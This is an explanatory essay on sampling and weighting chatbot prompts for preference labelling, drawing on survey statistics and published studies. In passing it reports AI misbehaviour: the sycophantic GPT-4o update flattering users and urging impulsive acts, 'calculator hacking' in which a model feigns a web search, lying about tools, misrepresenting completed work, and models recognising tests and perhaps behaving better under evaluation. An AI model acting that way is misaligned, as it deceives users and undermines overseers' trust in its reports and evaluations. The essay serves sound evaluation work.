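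Across ten versions of the chatbot, the resulting reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often live users gave hearts. But the model sometimes penalized correct refusals, since people seldom give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward model with its own adversarial prompts. Live users gave 28% more hearts to the policy trained most heavily on them, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Too much of this training also produced sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

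The 0.95 correlation is good evidence that a model can learn what this group of users will reward. But the dataset counted every response without a heart as a negative example, including good answers to people who never use the feature, so the correlation isn't evidence about the other 99.9% of responses.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, and the update made it markedly sycophantic. The model tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later.

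OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

The checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the positive results from users. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings used in training, so it was unlikely to reveal that those ratings rewarded the wrong behaviour.

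OpenAI's account, which it called an early assessment, doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The account also doesn't show whether the problem was which conversations were rated or how users rated them. If most users enjoy flattery, ratings from every user would still reward it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this second problem in *Who's in Charge?*, where they found that Claude users gave more thumbs-ups than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions. A developer can avoid both problems by using logged prompts and having trained annotators judge the responses. Thumbs-down ratings are still useful for finding faults because, as OpenAI notes, they usually mean that something went wrong.

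### Prompts that someone writes on purpose

Paid writers can produce prompts that don't yet appear in any log or that couldn't be released under consent rules. InstructGPT's reward model learned partly from prompts that its contractors wrote. But such prompts reflect their writers. A contractor asked to write a message from someone who has just taken an overdose will probably describe clearly what happened, whereas a real message might be vague or misspelt, or mention the pills only in passing. The contractor's language, country and education also affect the prompt.

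Red-teamers, whose job is to provoke failures, have a stronger bias because they keep the prompts that work. Their collections therefore tend to overrepresent attackers and underrepresent people who are vulnerable or mistaken. Meta trained its safety reward model on adversarial prompts with harmful intent. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said its launch-blocking safety tests had focused mostly on malicious users, although it also tested questions about suicide and health. Prompt sets like these could easily miss a sycophantic response to an ordinary user in distress.

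A model can write synthetic prompts cheaply, including prompts for situations too rare to appear in any log. A designer can set their proportions exactly, for example 100 prompts for each of 50 scenarios. Because the designer chooses these proportions, they can't be used to estimate how often the scenarios occur among users.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has compared how well ordinary logged prompts and difficult prompts predict a model's behaviour in use. The study was an evaluation that collected no preference labels and trained no model on the results, so it is only indirect evidence about which prompts to label.

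In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the next model write the response. In a real application of the method, that model would be unreleased. An AI grader checked each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. The team used the share of responses with each fault to forecast its rate after release. Once the model was released, they graded real traffic the same way and compared the rates.

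The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. It included only users who allowed training on their data. It excluded Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), and any conversation with a file attached. The main results therefore cover consumer chat and provide little evidence about businesses or coding agents.

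One comparison was OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved and cover nine categories of disallowed content. Across three changes of model, the real rate in a category rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), while the Challenging Prompts tests did so in 7 (54%).

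Thirteen cases is a small number, and three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where every model had a recorded failure rate of zero. Without those three, the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10 for the difficult prompts. But the real rate of extremist content did change each time, and the difficult prompts failed to detect it. In another case, failures on violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the difficult prompts while the real rate fell by almost half. The prompts that an old model failed on are not necessarily the ones a new model will fail on.

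Simulation failed to beat a much simpler forecast that reused the previous model's rates. The team had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would do better for GPT-5.4. Simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Many rates had hardly changed between models, which made the old figures hard to beat. Simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other nine. Developers can't tell beforehand which categories will change, so they would do well to look at both forecasts.

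In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecasting error was a factor of 1.5. The largest, for "calculator hacking", was 21-fold. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Reusing the previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been off by a factor of about three.

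To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond to prompts from its own deployment and from its predecessor's. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation's software and the live product. With a perfect copy of the live product, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The older prompts were roughly one to three and a half months old, so over that period an out-of-date sampling frame caused less error than an unrealistic setting for the responses.

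A feedback project that uses agentic prompts from logs would face the same difficulty, because each new response may call tools that the original conversation never used. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 internal coding sessions, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools. It gave that model the original session, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool calls and read-only network access. OpenAI then used a judge model to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. The judge labeled the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the rate was 11.6%.

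### Why models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from real use or from a test. It classified 98.9–100% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When it mistook real traffic for a test, the user was often doing schoolwork or trying out the model's abilities.

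The traditional tests in this comparison were benchmarks and constructed scenarios. They did not include the Challenging Prompts, which come from real traffic, so the result concerns artificial prompts rather than difficult ones. A model that can spot a test when asked also may not think about it unprompted. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench, the model recognised every conversation as a test when asked, but never mentioned an alignment test in its own reasoning. It mentioned one in 27% of cases on scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming, compared with 0.018% in real traffic.

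If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, feedback on hand-written or synthetic prompts may record its best behaviour. Annotators would compare two good responses and never see the bad one that a real user would get. The study didn't examine this, but the possibility is a reason to give written prompts the format and messiness of real ones.

OpenAI estimates that uniform replay can detect cases only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. In the invented log, the model fails on 100 critical prompts in 10 million turns, or one in 100,000. Replaying 200,000 turns would produce about two such failures, too few to study. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling likely failures and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but they did not try this.

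### Public chats as a substitute

Outside researchers can't draw prompts from a company's logs, so they often use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Its creators offered free access to a chatbot, and in return users agreed to let them publish the chats without identifying details. The original release has a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and a later one extends to July 2025.

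People who accept such an offer differ from other users. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) classified most of WildChat's Australian conversations as work-related, and found them more work-oriented than ChatGPT use worldwide. Part of the gap may reflect the country or a broad definition of work that included academic tasks. The version of WildChat used in the paper also omits conversations flagged as toxic, which would remove some high-stakes prompts.

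Projects can also ask people to donate their conversations. A different *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analyses 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It found local needs, including health, religion and earning money online, that a fixed classification scheme had put into generic categories. Donors still choose whether to take part, but a project can recruit in places that other collections cover poorly.

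To measure how much accuracy is lost by using WildChat instead of recent production data, OpenAI repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a free collection that was then two or three years old. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. They were still right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

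Errors were much larger for some kinds of behaviour than the average suggests. In the companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) identified six categories most connected with agentic work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Errors in these were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. WildChat therefore seems usable for ordinary chat but a poor source of agentic prompts. The check used ChatGPT traffic, which contains far fewer agentic conversations than Codex traffic, so it did not measure how well WildChat would work for a coding agent.

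Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models by their behaviour on WildChat and compared the result with a ranking from Petri, a tool that generates synthetic conversations to look for high-stakes failures. The rankings were nearly identical for the 11 models in both. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether this is because behaviour in ordinary chats gives some indication of high-stakes behaviour or because common faults dominate both scores. If common faults dominate, neither ranking is much evidence about rare situations.

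### Time windows, caps and duplicates

After choosing a log, the designer has to choose which dates to sample from. Williams and colleagues used long windows, hoping for broad coverage, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have worked better. For the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more within a single model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain some of the variation within a deployment.

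A short window captures few rare prompts. If the invented log covers three months, its 1,000 critical prompts amount to about 77 a week. A sensible compromise is to draw routine prompts from the last few weeks and critical ones from as far back as consent and storage rules allow. The designer then has to record each window, because a weight based on a year of critical prompts would overstate how many occur in a month.

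Because some people send far more messages than others, a designer also has to choose whether the sample should represent messages or people. Chatterji and colleagues made one sample in which users counted in proportion to their messages and another with at most six messages per user. A cap stops a few people from dominating the dataset, but it discards information if one person's messages cover many situations. A designer might therefore apply the cap to routine prompts and relax it for critical ones.

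Survey statisticians measure the cost of repeated sampling from the same people with the design effect. If each person contributes b prompts, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on two prompts from the same person, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

The donated conversations average about 162 per person. With an invented ρ of 0.05, the 202,590 conversations would carry about as much information as 22,000 from separate people. Companies usually remove account identifiers before analysis, so they need to apply any per-person cap before removing them.

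Exact duplicates, such as the repeated greetings in WildChat, need only one label. The designer should still keep the count, because a prompt that occurred 3,000 times represents 3,000 turns in any estimate of the failure rate. Near-duplicates need more care, because two questions about painkillers may differ only in the dose and need opposite answers, and software that removes similar text could delete the dangerous one. The designer should put each remaining group of near-duplicates entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, or the test will partly measure memorization.

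### Combining frames as use changes

No single sampling frame covers everything, so most developers will want several. Rated conversations are easy to combine with logs if users have consented to the use of both. The designer can treat rated conversations as a stratum of the log and sample them at a chosen rate, which makes the inclusion probabilities known again.

If the designer instead draws independently from both pools, a rated conversation has two chances of selection, and its inclusion probability becomes

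q = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

A conversation with a 0.2% chance of selection from the log and a 10% chance from the rated pool has a q of about 10.2%. Its weight should be about 9.8, not the 500 that the log chance alone would give. Rated conversations from opted-out users, written prompts and synthetic prompts are not part of the ordinary log. They can be used for training or to search for failures, but not in a weighted estimate of how often failures occur. Every prompt therefore needs a record of its source.

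These probabilities describe the period when the log was made, and how people use chatbots changes quickly. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, mostly because existing users changed their habits. Requests for technical help fell from 12% to about 5% of use over a similar period. More recently, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8% after the company released a new image generator in April 2026, and that users over 35 account for a growing share of messages in nearly every country.

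A category's share of messages can fall while the number of failures in it grows. Work-related messages dropped from 47% to 27% of the total, but their number more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day. At a constant failure rate, the number of failures would also have more than tripled.

Reweighting can bring an old sample partly up to date. To make the June 2024 mix match June 2025, a designer would multiply the weight of each non-work prompt by 0.73/0.53, or 1.38, and that of each work prompt by 0.27/0.47, or 0.57. This assumes that non-work prompts in 2025 resemble those of 2024, which becomes less likely as people bring new problems to the model. Reweighting also cannot supply prompts for a feature that launched after the sampling window closed. Until new logs accumulate, those prompts have to come from trial users, paid writers or a model.

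## Defining high-stakes groups and finding their prompts

A log doesn't record how much harm a bad response to each turn could do. Someone would have to sort all 10 million turns in the invented log to get its counts (1,000 critical turns, 100,000 sensitive ones and the rest routine). To sort a real log, a developer needs a definition of "high stakes" that people can apply consistently, and a way to apply it to millions of turns without much labor or computation.

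### What makes a prompt high-stakes

The stakes of a prompt depend on what could happen if the model responds badly. Five properties capture most of this:

| Property | Lower stakes | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | A dull birthday message | A fatal mix of drugs |
| Reversibility | A draft the user can still edit | A payment to a fraudster |
| Number of people affected | The user alone | Everyone on a town's water supply |
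| Vulnerability of the user | An adult with other sources of advice | A child, or someone in a crisis |
| The model's power to act | Text for the user to read | Tools that send, pay or delete |

The stakes of the same request can depend on what the model is able to do. "Clear out the old customer records" is a request for advice if the model can only write text. If the model can edit the company's database, it could misjudge which records are old and permanently delete current ones. Tool definitions are part of the prompt, so a classifier can take the model's abilities into account before the model responds.

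Grading five properties at three levels each would create 243 strata, far too many for 20,000 labels, so the designer needs a rule for merging them. One workable rule is to grade each prompt by severity and reversibility together, then move it up a level if the user is vulnerable, the harm could reach many people, or the model can act without a person checking. Adding up five scores works less well, because a prompt with several mild concerns could outrank a prompt with one fatal risk.

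Published definitions of "high-stakes" differ a good deal. In their classifier instructions, Sharma and colleagues count medical treatment, mental health crises, child safety and legal jeopardy as high-stakes, along with financial decisions above $10,000 or a fifth of someone's assets. They put romantic and workplace decisions in the middle and entertainment choices at the bottom. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied Claude usage data that Anthropic had opened to outside researchers and called a task consequential if it affects other people or is hard to undo. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, 56% of conversations with an actionable task were at least consequential, and 12% reached the lab's higher level, high-stakes.

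The lab rated nearly a quarter of legal and financial guidance as high-stakes. Anthropic's own researchers, using a different scale for people seeking personal guidance, rated 94% of legal questions and 80% of financial ones as high or extremely high-stakes, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. The studies covered different conversations, but the gap probably also reflects how each team defined high-stakes. A category that includes 94% of legal questions doesn't help much in choosing which ones to label.

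Errors at the boundary matter because the lower groups are so much larger. If a classifier wrongly moves 1% of the 100,000 sensitive turns into the critical group, it adds 1,000 turns and doubles that group's size. Errors of one level are also the most common. When Sharma and colleagues compared their main classifier with human ratings on a four-level scale, the two matched exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

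### Sorting prompts rather than responses

Defining the critical group as the turns on which the model did something dangerous has two problems. The responses that annotators will compare don't exist yet when the designer draws the sample, and the group would change whenever the model changed.

Sharma and colleagues' main measures depend on how the AI responds, which suits their purpose but not a sampling design. In one of their examples, a user thinks a neighbour is spying on them through a smart TV. If the AI agrees that this is "absolutely possible", the conversation rates as moderate "reality distortion potential", meaning a risk of leaving the user with false beliefs. If the AI questioned the idea and encouraged the user to test it, the rating would be "none". The measure therefore describes how Claude responded in a particular week. Their separate rating of the user's vulnerability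 describes the person, so a designer could use it to define a stratum.

Selecting prompts by past failures also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 5% of critical prompts, independently of each other. If a developer tests the new model only on prompts that the old one failed, the new model fails on 5% of them, which looks like a 95% improvement even though the models are equally good.

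OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes test sets of this kind, built around cases where existing models weren't giving ideal responses, and warns that their error rates don't represent live traffic. On the mental health set, failures fell from 73% to 7% between the August and October versions of GPT-5, a drop of 90%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65% improvement in live traffic. The selection of difficult cases could explain part of that gap, as could other differences between the prompts.

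Sorting by prompt means sorting by the whole conversation so far, because earlier turns, including the model's own, can change what the latest message means. A question about medicine doses looks routine until one reads that the user said goodbye to a friend an hour earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) adds that warning signs may appear in a separate conversation. OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" of such signs for use in later conversations. After this and related training, safe responses in tests that spanned several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI keeps the summaries only for a limited time, so a developer who sorts old logs may no longer have the context that made a turn critical.

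### Risks that no category names

A classifier built to detect named risks will leave prompts that carry other risks in the routine group. Until October 2025, OpenAI's standard safety tests covered suicide and self-harm but not emotional reliance on the model or other mental health emergencies. OpenAI then added both, and estimated that 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. If a designer had used the older list to sort a log and then labelled 19,000 routine turns, about six would have shown such signs, and annotators would have had to notice the pattern without being asked to look for it.

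The routine group therefore has to stay in the sample, and annotators need a way to mark a prompt as serious even if it fits no category. Designers can also look for categories before they fix the list. Sharma and colleagues had a model summarise conversations that users had rated, grouped similar summaries, and used the groups to help write their scheme. Later, a classifier meant to find people who treated the AI as their master also found people who made the AI call them master, which the scheme hadn't anticipated. Grouping works only for risks that occur often enough to form a group, so a risk that has occurred twice in 10 million turns will probably be missed.

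### Measured base rates

Companies have published a few base rates, in units that are easy to confuse:

| Unit | Kind of situation | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Suicidal ideation or intent, explicit or implicit | 0.05% | OpenAI |
| Message | Possible psychosis or mania | 0.01% | OpenAI |
| Message | Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | OpenAI |
| Weekly user | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | OpenAI |
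| Weekly user | Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | OpenAI |
| Weekly user | Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | OpenAI |
| Conversation | Severe vulnerability of the user | about 0.3% | Sharma and colleagues |
| Conversation | Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | Sharma and colleagues |

OpenAI calls its October 2025 figures initial estimates that may change materially. In its May 2026 account of safety summaries, it describes such cases as rare but gives no new rates. At the October rates, a random sample of 20,000 messages would contain about ten with signs of suicidal thoughts and two with signs of psychosis or mania. The critical group in the invented log, at 0.01%, is as rare as OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania.

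The rate per user is higher because one message in a week is enough to count the user. If U is the share of users with at least one such message, f the average number of such messages those users send, and M the average number of messages that all users send, then

rate per message = U · f / M

For psychosis or mania, the rate per message is a seventh of the rate per user, so f/M is about 1/7. If the average user sent 28 messages a week, an affected user would send about four that showed signs. This calculation doesn't work for the suicide figures, because the user rate counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs and ideation. A developer who samples messages needs the message rate, and also needs the user rate if they plan to cap the number of prompts per person.

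More recently, Anthropic measured how often users sought guidance on what to do in their own lives, a much broader group. It sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users to leave about 639,000, and found such requests in about 38,000 (6%). Because the filter counted each user only once, 6% isn't the share of all conversations.

### The Claude disempowerment study

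Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025 to look for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't their own, or with actions that don't reflect their values. Severe risk of each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations, and was most common for false beliefs. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or imminent danger, appeared in about one in 300.

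Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. Software development made up about 40% of conversations but had a rate below 1%. A designer could therefore use topic alone for a rough first sort, though more than nine in ten relationship conversations would still fall outside the group.

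Users' ratings would be a poor way to find these conversations, because people can only complain about harm they have noticed. These conversations tend to get more thumbs-ups than usual. In a separate set of rated conversations, this held for all three risks, and also when users had apparently adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice and showed signs of regret, for instance after sending a message it had written.

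Anthropic's training signal didn't reliably catch the problem either. The team wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering responses, generated 32 responses to each, and used a standard preference model to select the best. The rate of disempowering responses stayed roughly the same under stronger selection. The grader was noisy and the prompts were unrealistic, but the result suggests that the preference model had learned little about these situations from ordinary preference labels.

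Rates also change over time. In more than 500,000 rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the models, the users or the people who leave ratings changed. A designer who plans a sample around last year's rate could therefore find more or fewer critical prompts than expected.

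### Two-phase sampling

Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they study people with a rare illness and have no list of them. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009), by Graham Kalton, calls sampling relatively straightforward when the frame identifies the rare group and "a major challenge" when it doesn't.

Kalton and Anderson (1986), in *Sampling Rare Populations*, describe two-phase sampling as one way to find members of a rare group. Researchers first use a cheap, imperfect test to sort a large sample by how likely each person is to belong to the group. They then give a more expensive test to a smaller sample, drawn mostly from the likelier people. One survey of a rural American county used a household questionnaire to decide who should see a neurologist. For prompts, a classifier does the first test by scoring every turn in the log, and a person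 does the second by reading a sample from each band of scores.

Suppose the classifier has 80% recall, meaning that it flags 80% of critical turns, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. On the invented log it does this:

| | Critical | Not critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,999 | 10,799 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 9,989,001 | 9,989,201 |

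Only 7.4% of the flagged turns are critical. The classifier correctly labels 99.9% of non-critical turns, but there are so many of them that the other 0.1% amounts to 9,999 false positives. Still, a flagged turn is about 740 times as likely to be critical as a turn drawn at random.

The earlier plan to label 500 critical prompts assumed a perfectly sorted log. With this classifier, annotators would have to check about 6,750 flagged turns to find 500 critical ones, but they wouldn't need to compare responses for all of them. If checking a turn takes a tenth as long as a full comparison, checking all 6,750 would take about as long as 675 comparisons.

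The flagged share of the log is also a bad estimate of the base rate. It is 0.108%, nearly eleven times the true 0.01%. If the classifier's error rates are known, simple algebra gives the true rate:

base rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

When a group is rare, this correction is very sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If the developer believes the rate is 0.1% but it is actually 0.09%, the formula gives a negative number of critical turns. OpenAI similarly notes that because the events it measures are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change its own figures.

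### What the classifier misses

The classifier misses 200 critical turns, about one in 50,000 of those it doesn't flag. The missed turns probably aren't typical of critical turns. They may be vague, indirect, or written in a language the classifier handles badly, and the model being trained could easily misread them too. Suppose the model fails on 10% of the 800 flagged critical turns and 40% of the 200 missed ones. Each group then contains 80 failures, so a developer who sampled only flagged turns would miss half the failures.

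Random sampling would find few, if any, of the missed turns. If a developer used the entire budget of 20,000 labels on unflagged turns, the expected number of critical ones would be 0.4, and the chance of finding none would be 67%. By the rule of three, a sample with none would still be consistent with nearly 1,500 missed turns. A sample with one would give an estimate of about 500, because each sampled turn has a weight of about 500. The estimate is right on average, but no single sample can give one close to the true number of 200. A 95% chance of finding even one missed turn would require about 150,000 labels.

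Some unflagged turns still need labels. Without them, anyone estimating the critical failure rate has to assume that the classifier missed nothing, and risks that no category covers have no chance of being found. In the Claude study, a small model passed 110,233 conversations (7.35%) to a larger one for detailed rating, and the larger model never saw the other 1,389,164. If one in 5,000 of those had contained severe reality distortion potential, the true number of such conversations would have been about a quarter higher than the published rate implies.

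Sharma and colleagues checked the screening model by running it and the larger model on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. The screening model screened out about 12% of the conversations that the larger model labeled moderate or severe on at least one measure. That rate may not hold for ordinary traffic. The screening model passed about 22% of the rated conversations, three times its rate on the random sample, so the two sets evidently differed.

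Score bands make missed turns easier to find. Suppose the 100,000 unflagged turns with the highest scores contain 150 of the 200 missed ones. Labelling 5,000 random turns from that band would find seven or eight on average, compared with 0.1 if the 5,000 were drawn from all the unflagged turns. The other 50 would make up about one in 200,000 of the turns below the band, too few for any affordable random sample to find.

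A developer could also lower the threshold for flagging so that the classifier misses fewer critical turns. Kalton and Anderson recommend a loose first test for this reason, and cite a study of deafness in children that used a milder definition of hearing loss at home than in the laboratory. If a lower threshold raised recall to 95% and the false-positive rate to 1%, the classifier would miss 50 critical turns but flag 100,940 turns, fewer than 1% of them critical. A larger model could then filter the flagged turns before they reach the annotators.

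### Recall, precision and cost

Kalton and Anderson found that oversampling a stratum brings large gains only when the rare group makes up a large share of the stratum and most of the group is in it. In one of their examples, the rare group makes up 5% of the population and half of the oversampled stratum. The best design cuts the variance of an estimated average for the group by 90% if the stratum contains the whole group, but by only 28% if it contains half. Much of the gain comes as the stratum's share of the group rises from 80% to 100%.

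A formula in Kalton and Chen, in *Geographic Oversampling for Race/Ethnicity Using Data from the 2010 U.S. Population Census*, makes it possible to try this on the invented log. Let A be a stratum's share of the rare group and W its share of the whole frame. If screening someone out costs as much as a full interview, the best design cuts the variance by

1 − (Σ √(A · W))², summed over the strata

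With 80% recall, this is a cut of 77%, equivalent to having 4.4 times as many labels. Halving the false positives raises that multiple only to about 4.6, while raising recall to 95% with the same number of flagged turns raises it to about 15. The formula is a large-sample approximation and is inaccurate with only 20,000 labels here, but the comparison shows that a developer who wants to measure behaviour on critical prompts should improve recall first. For training, precision matters more, since 800 flagged critical turns may be plenty and false positives use up annotators' time.

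Kalton and Chen show that oversampling helps less when a full interview costs much more than a screening question. When the interview costs 20 times as much, the reduction in variance falls from 44% to 6% for Black Americans, who made up 12.5% of the population in 2010. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, who made up under 1%, it falls only from 45% to 26%, because finding them accounts for more of the expense. Critical prompts are rarer still, so efficient searching should remain worthwhile even when each comparison is expensive.

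The first phase also has to be cheap. Kalton and Anderson report a recommendation that the second test should cost at least six times as much as the first, and preferably at least 40 times. A classifier should easily meet that standard, but in the invented log it processes 500 turns for every one that a person labels. If a label costs less than 500 times as much as a classification, the developer will spend more on classifying than on labelling.

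### When the scores are badly calibrated

If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the turns it scores at 0.8 are critical. Few classifiers are that well calibrated on rare events. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't depend on calibration. It was designed to measure the error rate of deployed classifiers with few labels, but it can be applied to prompts if "error" means, say, a critical turn that the model handled badly.

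The method divides the frame into strata and then, within each stratum, draws items with higher scores more often. It sets the chance of drawing an item in proportion to its score raised to a power α. With α = 1, a turn that scores 0.81 is 81 times as likely to enter the sample as one that scores 0.01. With α = 0.5 it is nine times as likely, and with α = 0.25 three times, so a small α limits the damage when the scores are wrong. The estimate is

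Σ W_j · average of [ z · p_j / q_j ], summed over the strata

where W_j is the stratum's share of the frame, z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, p_j is the chance of a draw if all items in the stratum were equally likely, and q_j is the chance actually used. The ratio p_j / q_j does the same job as a Horvitz-Thompson weight, so bad scores make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, as long as every item can be drawn.

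Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the method on six datasets. The figures below show how many times smaller the mean squared error was than under simple random sampling:

| Dataset (error rate) | Labels | Strata only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private tabular data (0.44%) | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Private tabular data (0.44%) | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits, MNIST (0.99%) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
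| Breast cancer (2.46%) | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default (18.88%) | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The breast cancer result best illustrates the remedy. The scores matched the errors so poorly that using them alone did no better than random sampling, but adding strata produced the best result of the three. The combination isn't always best, though. On a smaller set of digits with 80 labels, scores alone did better than the combination (3.44 versus 2.20). On MNIST, a method that updated its sampling as labels came in also did better than the combination, but it needs labels in several rounds.

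Critical prompts would be a harder test because they are much rarer. The lowest error rate in these experiments was 0.44%, 44 times the share of critical turns in the invented log. The method also gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size, so the 10,799 flagged turns would receive about 22 of the 20,000 labels, and fewer than two of those would be critical. A developer would have to give the flagged stratum many more labels. The estimate would stay unbiased, because the formula weights each stratum by its share of the frame regardless of how many labels it receives. But the proofs that the combination can beat either method alone assume that labels are allocated in proportion to stratum size.

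### Combining several lists

Developers usually have more than one way to find critical prompts, such as a classifier, user reports and a search for the names of dangerous drugs. Kalton and Anderson describe a 1960s study of deaf people in Washington that also used several sources. The researchers compiled a list from schools, social agencies and organizations for the deaf, and surveyed everyone on it they found eligible. They also sampled one in 120 people from the general population, to check how complete the list was and to represent people it had missed.

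A prompt may appear on several lists. To avoid calculating its combined chance of selection, the designer can order the lists and count each prompt only on the first one that contains it. The random sample then covers only the turns that are on no list. Identifying overlap is easier with prompts than with people, because a turn in a log has an identifier, whereas survey researchers have to match misspelt names and old addresses.

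A second list also lets us estimate the classifier's recall without 150,000 random labels. Suppose the drug-name search finds 300 critical turns, and the classifier had flagged 270 of them. That suggests a recall of 90%. The true figure in the invented log is 80%, and the check could overestimate it like this because messages that name a drug are also easier for the classifier to recognise. Lists that work by different means, such as a classifier and reports from users' families, are less likely to miss the same prompts.

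## Dividing the labelling budget among groups

After sorting the log, the developer has to divide the 20,000 labels among the groups. Survey statisticians have solved this problem for estimating an average, but their solution gives a rare group almost no labels unless the developer also states how much each kind of failure matters. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the classifier sorts the invented log perfectly and that the model fails on 1% of routine prompts, 5% of sensitive ones and 10% of critical ones.

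### Proportional, equal and Neyman allocation

Let N_h be the number of prompts in stratum h, W_h the stratum's share of the frame, and n_h the number of its prompts that annotators label. Let S_h be the standard deviation of the outcome within the stratum, which measures how much its prompts differ from one another. When the outcome is simply failure or no failure and a share p fail, S = √(p(1 − p)). That gives 0.099 for routine prompts, 0.218 for sensitive ones and 0.3 for critical ones. As long as annotators label only a small part of each stratum, the variance of the estimated average failure rate is

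V ≈ Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h

Proportional allocation sets the number of labels in each stratum, n_h, in proportion to its number of prompts, N_h, so every prompt has the same chance of being selected. Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of labels. Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, compares the two by estimating the total 1930 population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24. A simple random sample has a standard error of 2.37 million people. Separating the 16 largest cities from the other 48 and sampling proportionally, with 6 large cities and 18 smaller ones, reduces the error to 1.37 million. Taking 12 from each group reduces it to 1.04 million, because the large cities differ so much in population that they need more than a proportional share of the sample.

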